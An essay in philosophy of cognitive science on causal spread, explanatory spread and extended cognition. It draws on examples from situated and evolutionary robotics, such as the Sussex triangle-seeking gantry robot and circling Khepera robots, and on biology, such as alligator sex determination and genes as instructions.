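# Causal spread and extended cognition: whether the causes of behaviour lie inside a system or in its environment

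## Inner and outer explanations of behaviour

Causal spread is a term from the philosophy of cognitive science. Michael Wheeler and Andy Clark used it in *Genic representation* (1999) for the discovery that something a system does depends on causes outside the part that people had previously credited with it. Extended cognition is the bolder idea that things outside the body are sometimes parts of a thinking process and not merely influences on it. Both belong to a long argument over how much of intelligent behaviour comes from inside the thing that behaves and how much from its surroundings, whether that thing is an ant, a person, a robot or a computer program.

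### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the standard illustration in 1969. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon describes an ant crossing a beach that wind and waves have shaped. The ant climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops to meet another ant and continues home. Drawn on paper, its path is an irregular series of segments that tends in one direction. Someone who saw the unlabelled drawing might take it for the path of a skier on a rocky slope, a sloop sailing upwind among shoals, or even a student searching for the proof of a theorem.

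The track bends because the ant has only a general sense of where home lies and cannot see far ahead, so it deals with each obstacle when it reaches it. Simon asks how differently from the ant a machine would behave if it had the ant's size, similar legs and senses, and a few simple rules, such as trying to climb steep slopes obliquely and trying a detour at impassable obstacles. He hypothesises that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of its behaviour reflects the complexity of the beach. We can test this by checking whether a few simple properties of the ant are enough to account for what it does on this beach and on similar ones. Ants are very complicated at the level of cells and molecules, but most of that detail may make no difference to where they walk.

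The bends in the ant's track come mainly from the beach, but the overall direction comes mainly from the ant. An ant with no sense of where home lay would wander over the same sand and get nowhere in particular, while an ant with that sense would walk more or less straight across flat sand. So the answer to why the ant went that way depends on which feature of the route is being explained.

In this kind of discussion, a system is whatever collection of parts someone treats as the thing that behaves, and its environment is everything else that affects it. The line between them can move. Simon moves it when he replaces "ant" with "man" and claims that human beings, too, are quite simple. He restricts the claim to human thinking, leaving out glands and viscera, and he counts memory as part of the environment to which a person adapts, because people store a great deal of information in it. Only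 the basic machinery of thought and its few limits remain inside the system. This makes the claim easier to believe but somewhat less surprising, since a chess player's knowledge of openings now belongs to the player's environment. If memory is counted as part of the person, people are much less simple.

### Two ways to do a jigsaw

Clark's example of a jigsaw puzzle, retold in Wheeler's *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, illustrates the contrast. One way to do a jigsaw is to look at the pieces, work out the entire solution in the head by imagery and inference, and only then carry it out by hand. If something goes wrong, the solver returns to thinking and makes a new plan. The other way is to pick pieces up, rotate them to see what they might match, and try likely ones in the gap.

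Both solvers need a brain and hands. For the planner, the table supplies only a problem, some visual information and a place to carry out a finished solution. For the solver who handles the pieces, each rotation turns the problem into an easier one, and the shape of the piece determines whether it fits, leaving less to work out in the head. Wheeler calls the planner's way of thinking the "Cartesian" image of intelligent action, setting aside how far Descartes really held it.

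People often work like the second solver. Kirsh and Maglio studied players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together, and argued in 1994 that some of the players' moves make sense only as ways of simplifying the problem. They called these epistemic actions, which uncover information that is hidden or hard to compute mentally. Pragmatic actions, by contrast, bring the player physically closer to the goal. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers describe similar habits, such as doing long multiplication on paper or shuffling Scrabble tiles to think of a word.

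The planner depends heavily on internal representations of the pieces, which the other solver can partly do without. An internal representation is an inner state that guides behaviour by standing for something. If the planner's mental image of a corner piece is wrong, the hand will go to the wrong place, whatever the real piece looks like. Many inner states affect behaviour without being representations. Tiredness, for example, makes people worse at jigsaws, but it does not guide the hand by standing for a piece.

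### Why cognitive science looked inside

Cognitive scientists from the mid-twentieth century onward mostly took the planner as their model, in large part because of the computer. *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (2007) describes the traditional view that thinking is the same kind of process as a calculator's. On this view, the sense organs turn stimulation into a code, the nervous system manipulates the code according to rules, and some of the resulting symbols cause the body to move. The nervous system therefore does the job of a computer's central processing unit. By extension, the central processor of any system is the component that people ordinarily credit with producing its behaviour, such as an animal's brain, a robot's control network, or the language model inside a larger program. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, this classical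 approach assumes, among other things, that one can understand cognition by focusing primarily on an organism's internal processes.

There was also a good argument for the assumption. The information that reaches the senses seems too poor to explain what people perceive and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* gives the example of vision. Infinitely many arrangements of surfaces could produce any given pattern of light on the retina, yet people see one arrangement, at once and usually correctly. Noam Chomsky similarly argued that the sentences an infant hears do not contain enough information to determine the grammar the infant acquires. If the input is that poor, something inside the system has to supply the rest. The orthodox proposal was that the mind does this by unconsciously drawing inferences from background knowledge. To judge an object's size, for example,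 the visual system would combine the size of its image on the retina with information about its distance.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added an argument from the structure of thought, which Wheeler summarises. Anyone who can think that Elsie loves Murray can also think that Murray loves Elsie. Inner symbols that recombine according to rules would explain why the two abilities come together. This explanation requires recombinable symbols, but it is less obvious that they have to be inner ones. William Bechtel proposed that, for activities such as mathematics and formal deduction, the recombinable symbols are the public ones, on paper or in speech, and that the brain is a network that has learned to work with them but has no such symbols of its own.

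None of these people denied that surroundings affect behaviour. Simon was as orthodox as anyone, and in 1976 he and Allen Newell proposed that a suitably organised system of physical symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. The orthodox view was that the environment presents a problem and the intelligence in a behaviour comes from the inner processes that solve it.

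### The objection from robotics

The psychologist J. J. Gibson had already challenged the premise that sensory input is poor. He argued that it looks poor only if one considers a single retinal image. A moving animal receives a changing pattern of light, and some features of the change reliably indicate what is there. For example, the edges of a square and a diamond transform differently as an observer walks towards them, so the observer can tell the shapes apart without inference.

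Robot builders put this idea into practice. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute ran from 1966 to 1972, worked like the jigsaw planner. Its camera viewed a room containing coloured blocks, a computer built a symbolic model of the scene, and a program called STRIPS combined the model with stored descriptions to produce a plan, which Shakey then carried out. Some tasks took days. Shakey also worked only in surroundings that its makers had carefully arranged to make the images easy to process, so even this robot's success depended partly on the room.

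Rodney Brooks, the leading figure in what became known as situated robotics, dropped the internal model and the plan. Where Shakey would have consulted an internal description, a situated robot repeatedly senses its environment. In Brooks's robot Allen, the sensors fed directly into three mechanisms that competed for control. Avoid made the robot stop and turn when something was in its path, Wander sent it off in a random direction, and Explore steered it towards a chosen target. This competition produced flexible behaviour that looked purposeful, though no part of Allen contained a plan of the route. Brooks's slogan was that a robot can "use the world as its own model". His reason was practical, since a detailed inner model takes a lot of computation to build and keep up to date, which may be too slow for a robot that has to act quickly.

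Two studies from the late 1990s illustrate the two approaches on the same problem. Clark and Chris Thornton argued in 1997 that many learning problems depend on relations that are statistically invisible in the raw input. Telling small objects from large ones is one such problem, because a small thing nearby and a large thing far away can look alike to a sensor. Learning algorithms in common use at the time failed on such problems when given the raw data, and Clark and Thornton concluded that a successful learner must first recode the data internally. A year later Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer used simulated evolution to develop simple neural networks for controlling a mobile robot, which had to stay close to large cylinders and avoid small ones. Most of the successful networks drove the robot in circles. This produced a regular cycle in the sensor readings, which the simple networks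 could exploit without recoding anything.

This is strong evidence that movement can replace some inner processing, though it is less clear what kind of replacement this is. Wheeler points out that one can see the circling as a real alternative to computation, available only to things with the right sort of body. One can equally see it as the data restructuring that Clark and Thornton described, done by wheels.

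The larger claim, that intelligence in general needs no inner representations, faced more difficulties. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often took his paper "Intelligence without representation" to advocate no representation at all. Wheeler notes that situated roboticists object to detailed inner models, but not necessarily to every kind of representation. Even Allen is a disputable case, because its mechanisms send one another signals that amount to "stop" or "go ahead", and whether these are representations depends on one's theory of representation.

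Some behaviour concerns things the senses cannot reach. Mohan Matthen imagines an animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and works out from these how to get from B to C. It is hard to see how it could do this without some inner record of how the three places are related. Clark himself, writing with Josefa Toribio, called some tasks "representation-hungry", among them thinking about unicorns and about what would happen if one sawed through a tree. Observing the world cannot replace an inner model in these tasks, because what they concern is not there to observe. The robots showed that some behaviour researchers had thought required inner models does not, but the older view remained largely convincing for planning and imagining.

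### Causes, explanations and parts

There are three separate questions about the environment's role in a behaviour: whether it contributes to the behaviour, whether it explains the behaviour, and whether it is part of the mind that produced the behaviour. It is easy to move from answering yes to one to answering yes to the next.

A cause of a behaviour is, roughly, something that makes a difference to it, in that the behaviour would have been different if the cause had been. Every behaviour has many causes both inside and outside the system, so finding an outer cause is not in itself a discovery. When Allen swerves round a chair, the causes include its sensors and wheels, the chair, the grip of the floor and the charge in the battery.

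To explain behaviour is to pick out the causes that answer a particular question, usually why one thing happened rather than another. The chair explains why Allen swerved rather than rolling straight on. To explain why Allen swerved when Shakey, in the same spot, would have stopped to build a model, one has to look at how each robot works.

One can also ask what is part of the system that produces the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses an example from baking. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. So something can cause an outcome, and even belong in its explanation, without being part of the system. A part can also contribute little to the outcome, as salt does to the scone's rising.

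In an experiment by Taylor Martin and Daniel Schwartz, children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pie pieces about than when they could only look at them. Being able to handle the pieces therefore helps to explain why children did better in one condition than in the other. Defenders of embedded cognition say that the children's thinking depended on the pieces but took place inside the child. Defenders of extended cognition could say that the pieces were part of the thinking. Both would expect the same scores, so the scores cannot be used to tell which view is right.

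This differs from an older question, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge raised in the 1970s, about whether the meaning of a thought depends on the thinker's physical surroundings or linguistic community. One can agree with them that it does and still hold that thinking happens entirely inside the head, because their claim concerns what a thought is about, not where the processes that produce behaviour are.

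## What causal spread is

Causal spread, as Wheeler and Clark use the term, occurs when a piece of behaviour turns out to depend also on something left out of the initial explanation. People usually start with an idea of what produced the behaviour. For example, they attribute a chess move to the player's brain, or a robot's path to its control program.

According to Wheeler (2007), in *Traits, Genes, and Coding*, causal spread occurs when a phenomenon turns out to depend on causes "external to the system previously or intuitively thought responsible" for it. These causes can be inside the skin, as long as they are outside the system people had credited.

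The housefly's eye, described in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998), is a good example. As a fly moves forward, the image of a nearby object drifts slowly across its eye if the object is ahead and quickly if it is to the side. The facets of the eye sit closer together at the front, so a point at a given distance takes the same time to cross one facet's field of view wherever it is. The motion detectors behind the facets can therefore all be alike, and no neural circuit has to correct for the difference in speed. For someone who had attributed the correction to the fly's neurons, this is causal spread, even though the eye is part of the fly.

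Causal spread can be unremarkable. Wheeler's example is a C program, which people ordinarily think of as a set of instructions for a computation. The program is nearly useless without a working operating system. Someone who had thought the program was the only cause would have to add the operating system, but would have no reason to stop thinking of the program as a set of instructions.

### When the new cause makes the difference

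Sex determination in the Mississippi alligator is a more troublesome case. The alligator lays its eggs in a nest of rotting vegetation, which gives off varying amounts of heat. Eggs that are cooler during a critical period of development hatch as females, and warmer ones hatch as males. Because the eggs' temperatures differ during this period, a clutch usually contains both sexes. Wheeler concedes that this seems a hit-and-miss way to keep the numbers of males and females roughly equal, but it works well enough.

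Every egg needs some warmth to develop, but in alligators the degree of warmth also determines whether the animal is male or female. Someone who expected genes to determine an alligator's sex, as they do in humans, would have missed the cause of that difference. Wheeler calls causal spread non-trivial when, as in this case, the newly found causes are at the root of a distinctive feature of the phenomenon. The operating system, by contrast, supports everything the C program does but doesn't explain why the program prints one answer rather than another.

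The operating system can also be a non-trivial cause, though. Suppose a C program lists the files in a folder without sorting them. The files appear in whatever order the file system supplies, so nobody could explain that order from the program alone. Similarly, nest temperature explains why a hatchling is male but not why it is an alligator. Whether a cause is trivial therefore depends on which feature one wants to explain.

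For behaviour, the features that matter are those people usually take as signs of intelligence. In *Friends Reunited*, Wheeler (2005) accordingly calls causal spread non-trivial when factors outside the nervous system account for the richness and flexibility that people normally associate with control by representations.

Infants' reaching errors are a possible example of causal spread. An infant who has repeatedly reached for a toy in one place will often reach there again after watching someone hide it in another. Pfeifer and Scheier report that the error disappears if experimenters attach a weight to the infant's arm, or if the infant is upright rather than sitting. They take this as evidence that the error comes from the dynamics of reaching and that no inner representation of a decision lies behind it. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. We would not expect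 weight or posture to matter if the error came only from what the infant remembers or believes about the toy. But the bias also grows with the number of earlier reaches, so something in the infant must carry a trace of them.

### Causes that an explanation can leave out

Explanatory spread occurs when a factor previously thought dispensable turns out to be needed in any sufficient explanation of a phenomenon. In Wheeler's account, it accompanies non-trivial causal spread, because the newly found cause explains part of what had been attributed to the old one.

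Mameli (2005) borrowed the terms "causal spread" and "explanatory spread" for a study of biological inheritance and defined them separately, which makes it easier to see how one can occur without the other. Any explanation leaves out most of the causes of what it explains. DNA is not causally sufficient for an organism, since it produces nothing in the vacuum of outer space. It could still be explanatorily sufficient, meaning that a good explanation may take everything else it needs for granted as background. If it were, biologists who discovered another chemical that developing cells require would have found causal spread without explanatory spread, because they would have added to the list of causes without changing the explanation.

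Mameli disagrees, and gives the example of human legs. Studies of microgravity indicate that gravity plays an important part in the development of muscle and bone, especially in large vertebrates. Gravitational acceleration is about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth, 26 on Jupiter and 0.6 on Pluto, and a child who somehow grew up on Jupiter or Pluto would have legs of a very different shape. A satisfactory explanation of the usual shape therefore has to mention gravity. People already knew that children are subject to gravity, but their view of how much it contributes changed.

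People overlooked gravity's role in shaping legs because gravity is practically the same wherever humans grow up, so none of the natural variation in leg shape comes from differences in gravity. Comparing people would therefore never reveal it as a cause. For this reason, Mameli recommends studying organisms in abnormal environments, just as geneticists study mutants. The contribution of a constant environment to a robot's behaviour is likewise hidden until something disturbs that environment.

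Vitamin C is a less clear case. Humans cannot make it, and without it their bodies produce abnormal collagen, which leads to ulcers, bad gums and other symptoms of scurvy. Mameli puts vitamin C in the foreground of the explanation of healthy gums, but one could object that it is only an ingredient, like oxygen. It plainly explains why one sailor has scurvy and a shipmate with fruit does not, but it is less obvious that it explains the structure of healthy gums in the way that temperature explains the sex of an alligator. Mameli admits to having no general rule for sorting causes into foreground and background.

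Explanatory spread can also carry over from one explanation to another. Mameli imagines a bakery whose cake tastes equally good every Saturday. If the taste depends on the recipe, the flour, the oven and the bakers' skill, then explaining why it is the same every week requires explaining how each of these stays the same. That explanation may have to include the owner's policy on buying flour. Likewise, if gravity helps explain the shape of legs, its constancy helps explain why children's legs resemble their parents'.

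Mameli counts the discovery of any new causal factor as causal spread, whereas Wheeler requires the factor to lie outside the system people had already credited. Discovering a previously unknown gene would therefore qualify under Mameli's definition, but not under Wheeler's if genes were already credited. Wheeler's definition is more useful for arguments about inner and outer causes because it specifies which way the explanation has moved.

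### The robot and the triangle

The main worked example of causal spread in behaviour is a robot from the University of Sussex. It upset the expectation that a robot must work as Shakey did, from an inner description of its surroundings. Wheeler, in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, treats working from such a description as the general principle of classical robotics. To tell a triangle from a rectangle, a classical robot would presumably find the edges in its camera image, build a description of the shape and compare it with descriptions in memory.

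Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, used artificial evolution instead. Their robot was a cylinder about 15 centimetres wide that hung from a moving frame, or gantry. A camera inside it pointed down at a slanted mirror, which turned to reflect whatever lay in front of the robot. A small neural network controlled two imaginary wheels, and a computer converted their speeds into movements of the gantry. This let the researchers run trials for long periods without a fleet of mobile robots. The scoring program had access to the robot's exact position throughout, but the network did not.

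The camera produced an image of 64 by 64 pixels, but each controller could sample only three circular patches of it, called receptive fields. The network received only the average brightness of each patch, on a scale from 0 to 15. The artificial genes specified the position and size of the patches as well as the wiring of the network, so the patches and the wiring evolved together.

Each generation had 30 controllers, and testing them all took about an hour and a half. The best one went into the next generation unchanged. The others were bred with small random mutations, and high scorers were more likely to be parents.

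In the relevant experiment, the researchers fixed a white paper rectangle and a white paper isosceles triangle to a dark wall. Both were 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 centimetres high. The robot started near the opposite wall, from four positions and orientations that together favoured neither shape. Its score depended on its distance from the two shapes at 20 moments during the run. It earned points for being close to the triangle, with triple points within a certain distance, and lost points for coming too close to the rectangle.

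After about 15 generations, some controllers took the robot to the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. The population had already evolved in an earlier experiment to approach a small white target, and that experiment had started from controllers evolved to approach a large one. Their common ancestor was a random network that the researchers had picked by eye because it behaved interestingly. Still, 15 generations of 30 controllers is a modest search for a task that looks like shape recognition.

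The fittest controller used only two of its three receptive fields. The behaviour at each combination of signals was as follows.

| Field 1 | Field 2 | Movement of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | turns on the spot |
| high | low | turns |
| medium high | medium high | turns |
| high | high | turns |
| low | high | goes straight ahead |

When both fields are dark, a group of four units in the robot's network keeps it turning. When only field 1 is bright, it activates a motor unit that also turns the robot. When both signals are medium high, the inputs to two other motor units tend to cancel out, so the turning unit controls the movement. When both are high, inhibitory connections silence the rest of the network and only the turning unit stays active. When only field 2 is bright, a second motor unit is active along with the turning unit, and the two drive the robot straight ahead.

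The connection to triangles depends on where the fields are and what is on the wall. In a simplified picture, field 1 lies directly above field 2, and both sweep from dark wall onto white paper as the robot turns. At the rectangle's vertical edge they reach the paper together, so both signals go from low to high at the same time and the robot turns throughout. The triangle is wider at the bottom, so at its slanting edge the lower field reaches the paper while the upper one is still on the dark wall. While this lasts, field 1 is low and field 2 is high, which is the only combination that sends the robot forward.

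The real robot behaved less tidily. It often fixed on the edge of the rectangle as well and set off towards it. But as it came closer, the white area grew until it filled both fields, and the robot turned away towards the triangle. As it approached the triangle, the growing white area also made field 1 go high, but because of how the fields lay relative to the triangle's shape, a very small turn took field 1 off the paper again while field 2 stayed on it. The robot then carried on, usually only slightly off its original line. When it arrived, it either stopped or slowly turned away and looped back.

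The feature to explain is the robot's preference for triangles over rectangles. The network supplies a rule for when to turn and when to go forward. The placement of the fields and the slant of the edge make that rule a way of choosing between shapes. Anyone who had assumed that the discrimination took place in the network would have to give these two factors some of the credit, so this is a case of explanatory spread as well as non-trivial causal spread.

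Pfeifer and Scheier describe another robot, the Didabot, whose behaviour changed when its sensors were moved. Didabots are small robots with a sensor on each side and a network that turns them away from whatever stimulates a sensor. When placed among scattered polystyrene cubes, they pushed most of them into a few clusters in about 20 minutes. A Didabot does not detect a cube straight ahead, so it pushes the cube along until a second cube at its side makes it turn away, leaving the two together. With the sensors at the front, robots with the same network mostly avoid the cubes, and no clusters form. Whether clusters form therefore depends on where the sensors are as well as on the network.

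The gantry robot only distinguished two particular shapes on one wall. Judging by the geometry, it would probably also have approached other white patches that had a suitable slope but that nobody would call triangles. A defender of inner models could accept everything about this robot and reply that it solved an easier problem than recognising triangles. That seems correct, but it does not restore the original explanation, because people would still have been wrong about how the robot did the task it faced.

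### Robots that failed when the room changed

The gantry's builders also discovered by accident that their controllers depended on the lighting. At first daylight could reach the gantry, and controllers that had evolved to work by day failed at night under artificial light alone, while those that worked at night failed by day. Harvey and colleagues found this unsurprising in retrospect, since a controller's trials lasted perhaps three minutes in all, too short for the daylight to change much. They then shielded the gantry from most of the daylight. The steady light had been a cause of the controllers' success, much as gravity is a cause of the shape of legs, but it became noticeable only when it varied.

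Some controllers from the earlier experiments, in which the robot had to approach a single white target, relied heavily on visual features other than the target. When the robot started from a new position, or when the target moved, it tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. In the original set-up, an observer would have said that these robots approached the target because they could see it, but that explanation was partly wrong even when they succeeded.

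A third surprise came from a programming error that switched off the touch sensors and turned one of the network's touch inputs into a source of random noise. In the controller that was best at following a moving target, this noise fed the loops that made the robot turn on the spot when it had nothing white in view. If the researchers had fixed the error, the robot might well have lost its method of searching.

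The reflections and the faulty touch input are in one respect better examples of causal spread than the triangle robot, because they went against the expectations of the people who built the apparatus. Harvey and colleagues deliberately let the triangle robot's receptive fields evolve, hoping to show the value of doing so, and could hardly have been surprised that the fields' placement mattered. Their robot therefore shows causal spread relative to the classical picture of robot control, which they had already given up.

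Whether the spread was non-trivial varies by case. Constant lighting seems comparable to the operating system, because the controllers needed it but it does not explain why they headed for the target rather than another part of the wall. The reflections do help explain where the robot went.

### Sorting objects by driving round them

The gantry robot needed only a simple network because its fields suited the shapes it had to distinguish. A robot can also make its task easier by the way it moves. Scheier and Pfeifer's simulated robots, for example, circled cylinders to tell large ones from small ones.

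A small example from Clark and Thornton, which Pfeifer and Scheier reproduce, shows why problems like this one are hard. A learner has to predict an output from a pair of numbers. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 1) give the output 1, and the pairs (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 1) give 0. When the first number is 1, the two outputs are equally likely, and when the second is 2, the probability of a 1 rises only to two thirds. But the output is 1 exactly when subtracting the smaller number from the larger gives 1. Clark and Thornton call a problem type-1 if the regularity shows up in the raw data and type-2 if it appears only after such a transformation, which raises the question of what performs the transformation.

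Stefano Nolfi trained networks to tell walls from small cylinders using readings from the six infrared sensors of a Khepera, a round robot about 5 centimetres across. He recorded the readings from 180 orientations and 20 distances. Networks without a hidden layer classified 22% of the readings correctly. Those with a hidden layer averaged 35%, whether it had four units or eight. These percentages exaggerate the difficulty, because in many of the recorded positions the object was behind the robot, where it had no sensors, or too far away to detect. But the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object, so limited range doesn't explain all the failures.

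Nolfi then evolved controllers that could move the robot, and scored them by how long they kept it near the cylinder. The successful ones kept the robot moving back and forth and slightly from side to side in front of the cylinder, which held it within a narrow range of angles and distances. Controllers without hidden units did better on average than larger ones. Nolfi suggested that this was because larger networks have longer genetic descriptions, which give evolution more to search through, so the result may not show that the task needed less inner processing.

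Pfeifer and Scheier built circling into their own robot to see how it affected the data. They put a Khepera with a gripper into an arena with 15 small cylinders (1.5 centimetres in diameter) and 15 large ones (4 centimetres). The robot had to learn to carry the small ones to a home base. The large ones were too heavy to lift, and only a successful pick-up reinforced the movements that had led to it. Three simple processes ran at the same time. One drove the robot forward, another turned it away from obstacles, and the third turned it slightly towards anything at its side. Together, they made the robot circle any object it met.

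A robot circling a small cylinder has to turn more sharply than one circling a large cylinder, so the difference between its wheel speeds is greater. That difference alone is enough to tell the two sizes apart. The robot's eight infrared sensors had about a thousand possible values each, which gives about 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations, and readings from small and large objects overlapped considerably. Pfeifer and Scheier measured statistically how many independent dimensions were needed to describe the non-random variation in readings from six of the sensors. They found four when the robot was stationary at randomly chosen positions, two while it approached an object, and one while it circled the object.

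The designers chose the circling, so this robot shows that the strategy works but not that robots would find it unaided. The evolved robots show that they can, because nobody had built circling into them. In both cases the distinctive feature is sorting by size, and the shape of the cylinder and the robot's path round it account for much of what Clark and Thornton had attributed to internal recoding. They don't account for all of it, because the designed robot's network still had to learn which turning speeds went with liftable objects.

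Experience with objects may also help a robot that later relies on sight. In an experiment by Zieba and Bongard (2015), a robot first evolved to categorise objects with proprioceptive sensors, which register the state of its own body, then learned to rely increasingly on vision. It categorised objects more robustly than a similar robot trained on vision alone.

### Facts and expectations

The definition of causal spread refers to what people previously thought, which is odd for a term that is supposed to describe causes. The oddity is clearest with the passive dynamic walker from Cornell University, which Pfeifer and Scheier describe. This machine is a pair of jointed legs that walks down a shallow slope, powered only by gravity. It has no electronic controller, yet its gait looks strikingly human. Someone seeing it for the first time might assume that a hidden program was coordinating the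 legs, and would discover causal spread on learning that there was no program. The engineers who built it never thought a program was responsible, so they had nothing to discover, even though the legs and the slope were the same for them.

Causal spread is therefore a relation between the causes of something and an earlier explanation of it. This does not make it subjective in a worrying sense, because people's expectations determine whether the role of an alligator's nest is surprising but do not affect what the nest's temperature does to the eggs.

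It is harder to say whose expectations count. Wheeler raises this difficulty for genes. Every biologist knows, or ought to know, that development has a great many causes besides genes, so discoveries about nests and gravity might seem to upset nobody's explanation. Wheeler answers that many theorists are still tempted to think one could in principle compute the adult organism from its complete DNA sequence, an idea that belongs to what Wheeler and Clark call strong instructionism. People can agree that many causes matter and still reason as if only one did. This is plausible, but it means that a claim of causal spread needs some evidence about how people actually explain the thing in question, because otherwise it is too easy to invent a naive expectation and refute it.

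Explanatory spread also raises the question of how to choose which causes an explanation includes. If the choice only reflects our interests, then whether a factor belongs in the explanation depends partly on us. According to Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, most philosophers have followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that only a pragmatic answer like this is possible. Franklin-Hall proposes a principled answer based on a trade-off between abstraction and stability. Roughly, an explanation is better if it leaves out more detail, but also if it holds in a wider range of circumstances. On that approach, omitting gravity from an explanation of human legs makes the explanation shorter but less stable, though the loss of stability is hard to notice unless someone grows up off the Earth.

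Even with a principle of this kind, the answer depends on what one is explaining, as it did with Simon's ant. Farrell makes this point about genes in *Causal selection in context*. Their fine-grained influence makes them relevant to outcomes very close to them in the cell, but genetic explanations are also popular for outcomes much further removed. Once it is settled what is being explained, there is usually a fact about whether the old explanation was sufficient, though cases like vitamin C suggest that the line between sufficient and insufficient will not always be sharp.

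Another worry is that causal spread is uninformative because it is everywhere. All behaviour has outside causes, as Pfeifer and Scheier also stress. Trivial causal spread is therefore easy to find, since with a little ingenuity one can always identify an outside cause that nobody had thought of.

Non-trivial causal spread is not easy to find. Suppose someone presses the keys for seven times eight on a pocket calculator and it displays 56. The key presses are outside the calculator and explain why it displays 56 and not 63, but this is not causal spread, because the ordinary explanation already includes them. People already think of a calculator as turning inputs into answers, and they credit its circuits with the step from one to the other. Battery power and a tolerable temperature are also necessary, but they explain nothing distinctive about the answer. The jigsaw solver who plans everything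 in the head is in much the same position. The definition's reference to earlier explanations, which looked like a defect, is therefore useful, because without it every ordinary response to a stimulus would count as non-trivial causal spread.

The definition is biased, however, because it covers corrections in only one direction. Pfeifer and Scheier mention that moving a hand in a straight line looks simple but takes complicated control. Someone who learns this discovers that more of the behaviour comes from inside the system than they had supposed, and there is no matching term for that. A collection of cases of causal spread, however long, will therefore contain only cases where people had overestimated how much of the behaviour comes from inside.

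## Whether inner representation survives causal spread

The robot that approached triangles owed part of its success to where its receptive fields sat, and nobody found a description of a triangle in its network. Some people conclude from such cases that we should explain behaviour without inner representations. Causal spread alone does not support that conclusion. It also takes an assumption about what makes one thing code for another, and the argument is easier to judge with that assumption written out:

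1. An inner element codes for an outcome only if it fully specifies the outcome's distinctive features.
2. Where there is non-trivial causal spread, no inner element fully specifies those features, because outside causes account for some of them.
3. So no inner element codes for the outcome.

"Coding" here means representation that guides the production of something, as a recipe does, rather than describing something that already exists. An element fully specifies an outcome if someone who knew everything about the element, and nothing about its surroundings, could in principle predict the outcome. For example, someone who knew every connection in a robot's network could not predict where the robot would go if that also depended on the position of its sensors. The second premise is therefore hard to deny, so the argument depends on the first.

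### Maturana and Varela on genes

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made a version of this argument about DNA in 1987, which Wheeler discusses at length. They accept that changes in genes have dramatic effects on a cell, but object that people who say genes contain the information for a living being confuse "essential participation with unique responsibility". A country's political constitution is essential to its history, but it would be absurd to say the constitution contains the information specifying that history. In the same way, they argue, the whole network of interactions in a cell, rather than any single component, specifies what the cell is like.

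The view they attack has defenders. The geneticist Charles DeLisi wrote in 1988 that the chromosomes in a fertilised egg are the complete set of instructions for development and determine even the timing and details of how the heart forms. Wheeler and Clark call the assumption behind such statements strong instructionism, the view that an element codes for an outcome only if it fully specifies that outcome's distinctive features. This is the first premise of the argument against representation. DeLisi, Maturana and Varela all seem to accept it, but DeLisi seems to think that DNA meets the standard, while Maturana and Varela point out that it does not.

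Hardly anything meets this standard. A bread recipe does not specify what yeast does to dough, and a cook who follows it on a high mountain will get a different loaf, but it is still a recipe for bread. Computer programs fail the standard too, because they need an operating system and a working machine. If strong instructionism were true, almost nothing would count as an instruction, not even the ordinary ones from which we get the idea of an instruction. That is a good reason to reject the first premise.

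Wheeler thinks strong instructionism still gets something right. When we call one thing the recipe, we treat the oven and the flour as the background against which it works. Full specification would explain this asymmetry, because the recipe alone would determine the loaf. Anyone who gives up full specification needs another explanation of why the recipe codes for the loaf and the oven doesn't.

### Genic representation

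Wheeler and Clark replied to the argument with a less demanding notion they called genic representation. On this notion, an inner element can code for an outcome given a normal ecological context, meaning the surroundings in which it ordinarily has its effects. They based the notion on an analogy between how genes help produce an organism's form and how neural states help produce behaviour. A gene might code for long legs even though legs would grow differently under another planet's gravity. Likewise, a neural state might code for reaching towards a cup even though the arm's weight and springiness help shape the movement.

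An appeal to normal context isn't enough by itself, because we can treat either the system or its environment as the context. If we treat an alligator's genes as the normal context, the temperature of the nest determines whether the hatchling is male, and we could just as well say that warmth codes for maleness. We need a further criterion to distinguish genes and neural states from everything else that makes a difference.

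Wheeler's later work uses a test for proposals about what that something is. A proposal is too broad if it counts gravity or the temperature of a nest as coding for a trait. The test allows things other than genes to code. Wheeler would accept, for example, that a protein gradient running from front to back in a fruit fly's egg might represent something. But the test relies on our sense of which causes it would be silly to call representations. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar would drop any requirement of this kind because, he argues, no respectable concept of genetic information satisfies it. That could equally be a reason to drop the concept of genetic information.

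### Correlation, parameters and natural selection

The simplest proposal is that genes code for traits because they covary with them. If we change a gene and hold everything else constant, the trait changes systematically. Genes therefore carry information in the sense of Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, in which one thing carries information about another to the extent that their states are correlated. But the trait can also change if we hold the genes constant and change the temperature. According to *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray noted that we can treat a single developmental resource as the source of information and the rest as the channel, but that we have no principled reason for picking one resource over another.

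Correlation differs from coding in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) points out that correlation is symmetrical, so a man's sex carries information about his Y chromosome just as the chromosome carries information about his sex. Correlation also does not allow for error. When pregnant women took the drug thalidomide in the 1950s and 1960s, it stunted the limbs of many of their children without causing mutations. Biologists want to say that the children's genes carried the usual instructions and that the drug stopped the body from following them. If coding were only correlation, the human genome would contain the instruction to grow rudimentary limbs when exposed to thalidomide.

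The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith suggested that genes set parameters for development, meaning that they fix values that determine which of several possible courses a developing organism takes. This is a fair description of what genes do, but it also describes the temperature of an alligator's nest.

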